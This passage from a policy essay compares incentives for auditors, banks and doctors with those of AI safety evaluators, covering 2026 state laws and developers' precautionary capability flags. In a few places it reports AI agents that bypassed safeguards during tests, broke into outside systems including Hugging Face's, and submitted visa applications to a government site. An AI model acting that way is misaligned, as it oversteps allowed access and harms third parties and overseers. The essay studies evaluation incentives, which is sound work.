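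Takáts suggests lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, and the bank would go back to reporting only suspicious transfers even with a fine of $100,000. He also concludes that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators will then search harder, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine gives it a stronger reason to report. If the harm in the example rose by half, the bank would start to report everything at a fine of about $46,000 instead of $68,000.

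### Reports and prosecutions in the United States

Takáts compared the model with American figures. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they found them suspicious.

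These figures fit the model but are weak evidence for it. They cover one country over a few years, with no comparison group. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, for instance if investigators moved to terrorism cases after September 2001. Takáts also assumes that the amount of money laundering stayed about the same, which is hard to check because laundering is secret.

The number of reports has since grown to about seven times its 2004 level, partly because more kinds of business now have to file them. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025.

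Investigators search these reports constantly, but few of their cases begin with one. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations opened by Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators in 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires suspicious activity reports and routine reports of large cash transactions. But 88.6% of the investigations had at least one such filing about the main suspect. A report that nobody noticed when it arrived may therefore become useful later, when its subject is investigated for another reason. Takáts's model leaves out this benefit because it treats reports only as a way of choosing whom to investigate.

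Official figures do not give the share of suspicious activity reports that proved useful. In five FBI programmes, about 20,000 of the reports from 2025, roughly 0.4% of the year's total, named someone under investigation, though other agencies use the reports too. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said that the data helped them find new leads. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less reliable.

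Regulators have begun to reduce the pressure to report. In October 2025 they said banks need not document a decision not to file a report, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on riskier customers. In the proposal, it accepts that banks cannot detect every illegal transaction (JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026)). In July the Federal Reserve made a similar proposal to pursue "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones, as Morrison Foerster reports in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). These changes would make a single missed case less dangerous for a bank. But FinCEN still imposes large penalties. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, the largest penalty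 it has imposed on a securities broker.

### Two Italian studies that disagree

Italy offers a better test than the American totals, because its authorities judge the quality of the reports they receive. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the supervisors followed it with action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased, so Gara and colleagues conclude that the authorities gained information without a loss of quality.

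Banks that lower their threshold for reporting also catch more real cases, so an increase in high-quality reports does not by itself show that they became better judges. Whether the share of useful reports held up matters more. But the increase counts against the extreme version of Takáts's model, in which extra reports contain nothing of value.

*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reaches a less favourable conclusion about Italy from 2009 to 2012. The country had just replaced fixed criteria for reporting suspected money laundering with a duty to assess each customer's risk, partly to reduce useless reports. The paper finds that false warnings probably increased. It also concludes that banks missed fewer cases, but this is inferred from a theoretical model because nobody can observe the laundering that banks miss.

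The two studies may both be right, because they examine different changes. The new duty left banks to decide what was suspicious. An inspector who finds a transaction that the bank should have reported asks why it did not report it, so the bank learns about a particular mistake. Gara and colleagues also cite Unger and van Waarden (2009), who found that a risk-based approach improved the content of reports in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, but only increased the number of reports in the United States, where supervisors relied on harsh sanctions.

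### Defensive medicine

Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests or treatments that patients probably do not need, which economists call defensive medicine. This resembles over-flagging, because patients are more likely to sue over a missed illness than over an unnecessary scan.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who were treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states limited malpractice claims during those years, for example by capping the damages a court could award. The researchers compared how patients' care changed in these states and elsewhere. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered hospital spending by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or on complications such as another heart attack.

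Kessler and McClellan found no sign that weakening the threat of lawsuits against doctors harmed heart patients. Harm would be expected if the threat had made doctors much more careful or skilful, so the extra care seems to have protected doctors more than patients. Their result applies to a reduction in liability, not its removal, and may not hold for other patients.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies a period when American service members on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Their spouses and children could sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and all of them could sue over treatment in civilian ones.

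Frakes and Gruber studied the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed patients towards civilian care. Service members gained the right to sue when they moved to civilian hospitals, while their families had it before and after. Frakes and Gruber used the change in the families' care to measure the effect of moving to a civilian hospital, and attributed any further change in the service members' care to the new right. They compared changes in care because service members differ from their families in age and health, which would make a direct comparison of their treatment misleading. They estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

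Both studies could have missed a small effect on health, because changing spending by a few per cent would probably alter few patients' outcomes. Neither counts correct and incorrect diagnoses, so they cannot show directly whether doctors became better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. But both compare people under stronger and weaker liability, so they are better evidence of the effects of a penalty than the before-and-after studies of auditors.

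### Conditions that may favour better judgement

The three professions differ in ways that could explain their responses.

| | Auditors | Banks | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false warning to the evaluator | The client may leave | Staff time, but no fine | Small, since an insurer or the government usually pays for the extra care |
| When the evaluator learns the outcome | Usually within a year | Often never | Often soon, but an unnecessary test may never come to light |
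| Response to pressure | Large firms more accurate, small firms more cautious | More reports, with mixed evidence on quality | More care, with no measurable gain in health |

**Evaluators should face a penalty for false warnings.** Takáts proves this within his model, where a fee for each report can keep a bank from reporting everything. For real evaluators it is an inference, though it fits doctors, who face little penalty for unnecessary care, and auditors, who can lose a client over a false warning. None of these studies changed the penalty for false warnings and measured the effect.

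**The evaluator should learn the outcome soon.** This is also an inference. An auditor knows within a year whether a client has survived, while a bank may never hear what became of its report. FinCEN's 2026 proposed rule quotes Congress's call for more regular feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement. The inspections in Italy suggest that feedback can help, but they came with the threat of sanctions, so the study cannot separate their effects.

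**Extra effort should be able to improve discrimination.** The best evidence for this is the difference between large and small audit firms. Both could lose clients through false warnings, and both saw the outcome within a year, so the first two conditions cannot easily explain why only the large firms improved. The studies show that error rates differed, but the reason is an inference. Large firms may have had more expertise and more money for better methods, or may have passed their most doubtful clients to smaller competitors.

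## Who evaluates AI systems, and what they are penalised for

AI evaluators test AI models and report whether they are dangerous. After 2010, credit raters risked being penalised if a borrower they had called safe defaulted, but AI evaluators face almost no legal penalty for wrongly calling a model safe or dangerous. The laws that American states passed in 2026 mostly fine developers, and the few penalties for outside auditors concern how they do their work. For now, outside evaluators have more to fear from developers, who may stop hiring them or giving them access to new models.

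### What an evaluator does

Large developers publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities and set a threshold for each. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give someone with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developers promise to add safeguards or hold back the release if a model reaches a threshold.

Evaluators have to turn the threshold into tests. To measure knowledge of weapons, they may give the model problems that specialists find hard and compare its answers with the specialists' answers. To measure hacking ability, they may build an imitation company network and see how far the model can break into it. They often switch off the model's safeguards to find out what it could do if somebody got round them.

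Evaluators have to judge whether the results mean that the model has reached the threshold, since no test reproduces the real danger exactly. A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the model may have failed due to poor tools or instructions from the testers rather than a lack of ability.

An evaluator misses a danger when it reports that a model is below the threshold and the model is not. A false alarm is the opposite mistake. Like a credit rater, an evaluator can miss fewer dangers by testing better or just by raising the alarm more often.

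Developers' own teams do much of this testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They know the model best and can test it throughout its training, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Some governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. There are also independent bodies such as METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete without human help. It too relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

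The new state laws add auditors, who mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety policy. An auditor might never test the model. If the policy is weak, a developer can pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

### Illinois fines the developer

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. The requirement applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

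The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the first chamber passed, sets fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state attorney general can seek these fines if a developer skips the audit, fails to publish required documents or report a serious incident, makes false statements about risk, or breaks its own safety policy. For a company just above the revenue limit, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

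The bill forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer is not fined merely for calling a model safe and being wrong. The ban covers overstating a risk as well as understating it, though an attorney general seems unlikely to sue a company for overstating one.

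Fining developers for breaking their own policies may even discourage warnings. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model whose hacking ability reaches a set threshold. If its testers report that a new model has reached the threshold, the developer must hold the model back or risk a fine, but it can release the model if they report that it falls just short. Developers also write these policies themselves, so a company that fears the fine can choose vague or high thresholds.

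The auditor faces no fine under the bill. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any serious departures and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The auditor does not have to report whether any model is dangerous, so it could be too strict or too lenient about compliance, but it would not be making the kind of judgement a rater makes about a borrower.

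### California regulates the evaluator

California has gone further in regulating evaluators themselves, with two laws signed in September 2026. MLex (2026) links the laws to incidents in which AI agents reached external computer systems during tests, and to lawmakers' growing reluctance to let developers evaluate their own systems.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may conduct an AI audit needed to comply with Californian law without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor must follow recognised standards, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose what it could not examine. It may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for the same work at the developer in the previous 12 months. If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general,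 but must first give it a chance to fix the violation or contest the removal.

Removal could end an auditor's business in California, much as the loss of SEC registration could end a rater's. But while the SEC can suspend a rater because its ratings proved inaccurate, AB 1405 does not make inaccuracy a ground for removal, so a careful auditor that reaches the wrong answer has not broken the law.

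SB 813 allows the state to designate expert evaluators as "independent verification organisations". Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, describes the scheme as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these bodies. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also requires the state to set up procedures for suspending a designation for conflicts of interest, misstatements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

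The state must also consider conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an evaluator's "integrity, objectivity, or competence". Officials might apply this to an evaluator that repeatedly missed dangers, or to one that raised alarms without good evidence. This provision is the closest either Californian law comes to penalising an evaluator for the verdict itself.

### New York, the European Union and the White House

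Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act with laws that mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with the same maximum fines for developers as in Illinois.

The European Commission can impose much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Among other duties, developers must test the most capable models for serious risks and give the Commission access for its own evaluations. A developer that missed a danger could be fined only if it had failed in its duties, for example by testing carelessly.

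The EU Act also allows fines on one type of outside evaluator, the notified bodies that certify some high-risk products, such as certain facial recognition systems. The Act requires them to be competent and independent and to avoid placing unnecessary burdens on the companies they assess. That last duty gives them at least some reason not to be overcautious, but they do not test large general-purpose models for catastrophic risks.

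The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains no penalties. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check whether their controls are working (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business Standard reports that the government does not choose the auditor or prescribe a method.

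On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether the controls work. If companies adopt the broader meaning, their auditors will have to judge the models too.

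| Rule | Who bears the penalty | For a missed danger | For a false alarm | For poor procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Not for an honest mistake | Not for an honest mistake | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditor | None | None | Removal from the registry |
| California, SB 813 | Designated evaluator | Possibly, if it casts doubt on competence | Possibly, on the same ground | Loss of designation |
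| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Not for an honest mistake | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Only if it failed in its duties | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | None | None |

### Pressure from the developer

A false alarm can cost a developer far more than any of the American fines. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $50 million a week. If an evaluator wrongly reports a danger and the company delays the release by four weeks to add safeguards, it loses up to $200 million and perhaps some customers to a competitor.

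The developer can pass some of this cost on to the evaluator. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The Illinois General Assembly text forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. Credit raters also earned ordinary fees, and Herpfer and Maturana found them lenient towards paying clients.

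The formula used earlier for raters, F / (F + M), shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a false alarm would lose an evaluator a $2 million contract (F), while a missed danger would do $500,000 of damage to its reputation (M). The evaluator would raise the alarm only if it were more than 80% sure there was a danger. If a new law raised the cost of a missed danger to $18 million, that threshold would fall to 10%.

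A developer might also drop an evaluator whose alarm was justified, which would make the evaluator even more reluctant to raise one. Non-profits and government institutes have less to lose from a cancelled contract, but they can lose access. A developer that is free to refuse a test can also decide how long it lasts, which version of the model the testers see and whether they can switch off the safeguards. An evaluator that expects to need the developer's help next year has to take this into account.

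Legal rights of access reduce this pressure but do not remove it. Illinois will give auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may still protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises and restricting what they write down or take away. These limits may be sensible, since the documents could help thieves or weapon makers, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions.

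### Blame for how a test was run

In the summer of 2026, some tests affected systems outside the laboratory. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside systems, MLex reports. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

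Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force on AI, said developers are to blame when their AI systems hack real websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." If the hacking happens during a test, the outside firm that designed or hosted the test could share the blame in practice, because the developer may stop working with it. In California, an evaluator can lose its designation for lapses in cybersecurity, which could include a test that escaped onto the internet.

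A penalty for unsafe testing would punish carelessness during a test, whether or not the evaluator was right about the model. An evaluator can protect itself by building more secure test environments, which helps everyone. It can also avoid realistic tests or give the model fewer tools, but then it may miss abilities that a more realistic test would reveal. So the penalty could lead evaluators to miss more dangers, even though it gives them no direct reason to be lenient.

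### How AI evaluators differ from raters

| | Credit raters | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of legal penalties | Against ratings that prove too favourable | Mostly for poor procedure |
| Who pays | Usually the borrower | Developers pay their own teams and hired auditors; taxpayers fund institutes; donors fund many non-profits |
| How often the bad outcome occurs | 3.7% of speculative-grade companies defaulted in 2023 | Too rarely for anyone to estimate a reliable rate |
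| How soon errors show | A default may come within months or take several years | A missed danger may show after release; a false alarm may never show |
| Form of the verdict | More than 20 grades | Usually whether a model has reached a threshold, sometimes with several levels |

The rarity of AI disasters matters most, because it makes an evaluator's accuracy hard to measure. Researchers could compare thousands of credit ratings with later defaults, and they still disagreed about how accurate the ratings were. An AI evaluator may judge only a few major models a year. If none of them causes a disaster that year, this is weak evidence of the evaluator's skill, because an unskilled evaluator would probably have had the same record.

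Warnings from AI evaluators also change the outcome more than most credit ratings do. A company rated BB usually stays in business, and investors can see whether it pays its debts. If an evaluator says that a model could help terrorists, the developer may block dangerous questions or restrict who can use the model. If no attack follows, that may be because the warning was false or because the safeguards worked.

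An evaluator with a single threshold also has fewer ways to express doubt than a credit rater. A rater with slight doubts about an A-rated company can lower the rating to A-, and few investors will have to sell. If an evaluator has slight doubts about a model near the threshold, it may have to choose between a verdict that triggers expensive safeguards and one that triggers none. It can explain its doubts in its report, but the developer's obligations may depend only on the verdict.

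### Proposals borrowed from finance

Lawmakers have borrowed more from company auditing than from the regulation of raters. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting many of its requirements, and leaves the California Board of Accountancy to investigate complaints against them. SB 813 requires the state to consider existing auditing standards when it decides which evaluators to designate. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton, a former SEC chairman, has also pointed to financial regulators that developed risk models with banks and other firms.

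An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to the way regulators once used credit ratings. It would have let private bodies certify AI models, and certification might have protected a developer from liability if its model later caused harm (summarised in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*). Developers would then have wanted the certificate even if it gave the public no information. Opp, Opp and Harris describe the same problem with credit ratings.

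Under the final law, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may consider that the developer had an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. A developer still has some reason to prefer an auditor likely to approve its work, though less than under the earlier version.

Neither version makes evaluators pay damages to the public for a wrong verdict. Section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act, by contrast, allows investors to sue a rater that recklessly failed to investigate. Like Section 933, AB 1405 does regulate the quality of the investigation. It also requires the auditor to sign a statement that it followed the law's requirements and to list any gaps in the evidence. An honest list would help readers, but an auditor that feared lawsuits could list so many gaps that readers couldn't tell which ones mattered.

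Pacces and Romano propose that raters pay capped damages for mistakes, even without proof of fault. This would be hard to apply to AI evaluators, because someone would have to establish when a prediction was wrong and how much of the error came from events nobody could have foreseen. Default records make this possible for bonds, at least roughly, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

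### Threats that have yet to arrive

The threat of penalties for outside AI evaluators therefore lies mainly in the future. The first compulsory audits in Illinois begin in 2028, and California's registry opens by 2029. Even then, the penalties will mostly be for procedural failures. A developer's own testers are in a different position because their employer can already be sued if a product causes harm.

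Federal policy could change this before the state laws take full effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published an outline that would allow stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Clayton's task force is considering compulsory incident reports. It has 120 days from its creation to deliver its own report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the deadline falls in early February 2027.

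Evaluators might also be liable under existing law. The Illinois text leaves other legal remedies in place, so someone harmed by a model could try to sue an auditor for fraud or negligence. The plaintiff would have to show that the auditor's fault contributed to the harm, which would be difficult if the auditor had only checked the company's compliance and never tested the model.

Stock market listings could expose evaluators to a more direct legal risk. Anthropic registered for its first public share offering in November 2026, and almost a third of its filing concerned risks, including those its models could pose, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. If a developer's registration statement named an outside evaluator as an expert, the evaluator might have to consent and accept liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act, as an accountant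 does. It could avoid this liability by refusing consent, as the credit raters did in July 2010.

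## Whether AI evaluators over-flag, and what would favour better judgement

Penalties for outside AI evaluators have hardly begun, so nobody can yet observe how evaluators behave under the threat of them. The nearest evidence is how developers judge their own models. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times treated a model as dangerous because their tests could not rule the danger out, but they have also cleared models in close cases. It is hard to tell whether they were too cautious, partly because flagging a model leads to safeguards, which can hide whether the danger was real.

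### Flags raised without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that makes a model harder to steal and blocks help with biological weapons. The company requires ASL-3 for any model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic could not rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested.

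Anthropic had already decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were needed, partly to gain practice in using them. The flag therefore reflects this plan as well as test results. Anthropic also said it might return to the weaker safeguards if further testing showed that they were enough.

Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses that label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory instructions. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching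 the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried it for a few hours each were impressed by its knowledge but found errors that could set back a partly trained attacker by months.

OpenAI raised the flag because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. A series of small improvements can carry a model past the threshold without any one of them looking important. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary label, again without definitive evidence.

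In February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability. The model had passed all three of the company's main hacking tests. In one, it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 8 for the previous version. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes success on these tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High label, because real targets have better defences. The model completed none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security firm.

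The latest case is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical", the level above High. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

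By OpenAI's own account, its precautionary flag on Astra proved justified within 25 days. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, since OpenAI was reporting two of the flaws Astra had found to the software's maintainers.

### Flags withheld

Developers have also decided that models were below a threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Helping people with basic training to make weapons | Not ruled out |
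| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | The same | Below |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in biology and chemistry | Not ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in cybersecurity | Below |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Below |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High in cybersecurity | Not ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Below |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same | Below |
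| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Not ruled out, then confirmed |

These verdicts are somewhat selective. Anthropic flagged Opus 4 but not the weaker Sonnet 4, and OpenAI flagged GPT-5.3-Codex but not its predecessor, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* calls "very capable" in cybersecurity. But a company can easily tell which of its models is stronger. It is much harder to know how capable a model must be to be dangerous, and the table gives no evidence that either company set its threshold correctly.

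Some of the differences were also small. OpenAI thought GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be classed as High. On the test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 87% of attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 90%, a gap of about three attempts in 102. The gap in the simulated network attacks was larger.

Anthropic's closest recent decision concerned its CB-2 threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 as well.

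Anthropic had recently reworded this threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older version was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model that can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its description of Mythos 5 nearly meets the older wording and is further from the new one, so the change may have affected the verdict.

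All these verdicts are weak evidence of how an outside evaluator would behave under threat of penalties. A developer bears the burden of its own flags, decides how demanding the safeguards will be and can rewrite the threshold. An outside evaluator does none of these things, and it may be punished for a mistake that the developer's own testers would only have to explain to their managers.

### Why a false alarm is hard to identify

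If nobody ever makes a biological weapon with Opus 4, Anthropic's safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been able to help, or nobody may have tried.

Because attacks are rare, false alarms would be hard to detect even without safeguards. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model creates a 5% chance of an attack each year without safeguards and a 1% chance with them, while a safe model creates no risk. After a year with no attack, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 49.7% if safeguards were in place, and only to 48.7% if they were not.

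Later tests will confirm some justified flags but will rarely prove a flag false, because a model that fails a test might have passed with better tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by switching off a model's safeguards in a controlled experiment and having people attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills.

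### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety filters and included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged a month before the trial began.

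The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. These steps resemble those needed to build a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial was much too small for the rates it found. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

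Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction in success and a substantial increase. People with AI help also tended to get further in the procedures, even when they did not finish them.

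The trial gives some evidence against a very large effect. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the non-profit that ran it claims "some confidence" on that point. But the result does not show that Anthropic's flag was a false alarm:

- Anthropic's threshold contains no number, and doubling a novice's chance of success, which the data allow, might count as significant help.
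- Participants could use several companies' models, so there is no separate result for Opus 4.
- Many participants did not get the most out of the models. Two in five never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, although the tasks often required judging by eye.
- Real attackers could work in teams, take more than eight weeks or use better tools. They would also have to find their own laboratory and materials, which would make their task harder than the trial.

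Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and newer models may help more.

Even a clear finding of no effect would not have made Anthropic's flag unreasonable at the time. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Most informed people therefore expected a large effect, and an evaluator who shared that view would have been right to worry, even if that view later proved mistaken.

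### Why evaluators might over-flag

Critics will blame an evaluator for clearing a model that later helps an attacker, but few people will notice if the evaluator causes a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. The public response to ChatGPT agent fits this pattern. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High label without definitive evidence. An OpenAI researcher, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. Both may have been right about the risk, but nobody gets similar praise for correctly deciding that a model does not need safeguards.

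"Cannot rule out" is an especially safe verdict because it is easier to defend when the evidence is poor. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can complete at least 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. If it completes one task out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as about 45%, using a 95% confidence interval, so the evaluator cannot rule out the danger. If it completes ten out of a hundred, the observed rate is still 10%, but the upper limit is about 18%, so the evaluator can rule out the danger. An evaluator that only wants to avoid blame can run the short test, flag the model and save the cost of the longer test.

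Scoring rules can also favour a flag. When OpenAI compares a model with its thresholds, it counts refusals as correct answers. This is sensible because a model that refuses may know the answer, but it also raises the score of a model that refuses questions it could not have answered. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 8.3% of the time.

Flags can also be hard to withdraw. In February 2026 OpenAI was still applying its High label in biology to new models. That is consistent, because it would be odd to clear a new model at least as capable as one already flagged. But if the first flag was too cautious, the later ones repeat the mistake.

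A company can also leave out doubt when it announces a verdict. OpenAI wrote in its document on GPT-5.3-Codex that it could not be certain the model was High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the model as the first that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). If evaluators flag more models on weak evidence and the public hears each flag as a firm finding, people will eventually take flags less seriously, as investigators did in Takáts's model of bank reports.

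### Why they might not

Flags can be disruptive. After the first warning about Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It later delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The flag was not the only reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites an incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

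Such costs give developers, and the evaluators they pay, a reason to avoid false alarms, but that reason is weaker when safeguards are cheap. Anthropic, for example, expected its filters on Opus 4 to wrongly block only a narrow range of requests and to raise its computing costs moderately. Cheap safeguards make developers more willing to accept flags, but they also reduce the harm a false flag does.

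A finding of "cannot rule out" can also give a developer a reason to test more thoroughly. In the hacking example, a company that wants to release the model without safeguards has to pay for the longer test. The rule therefore encourages better work when the evaluator hopes to clear the model, but worse work when it only wants to avoid blame.

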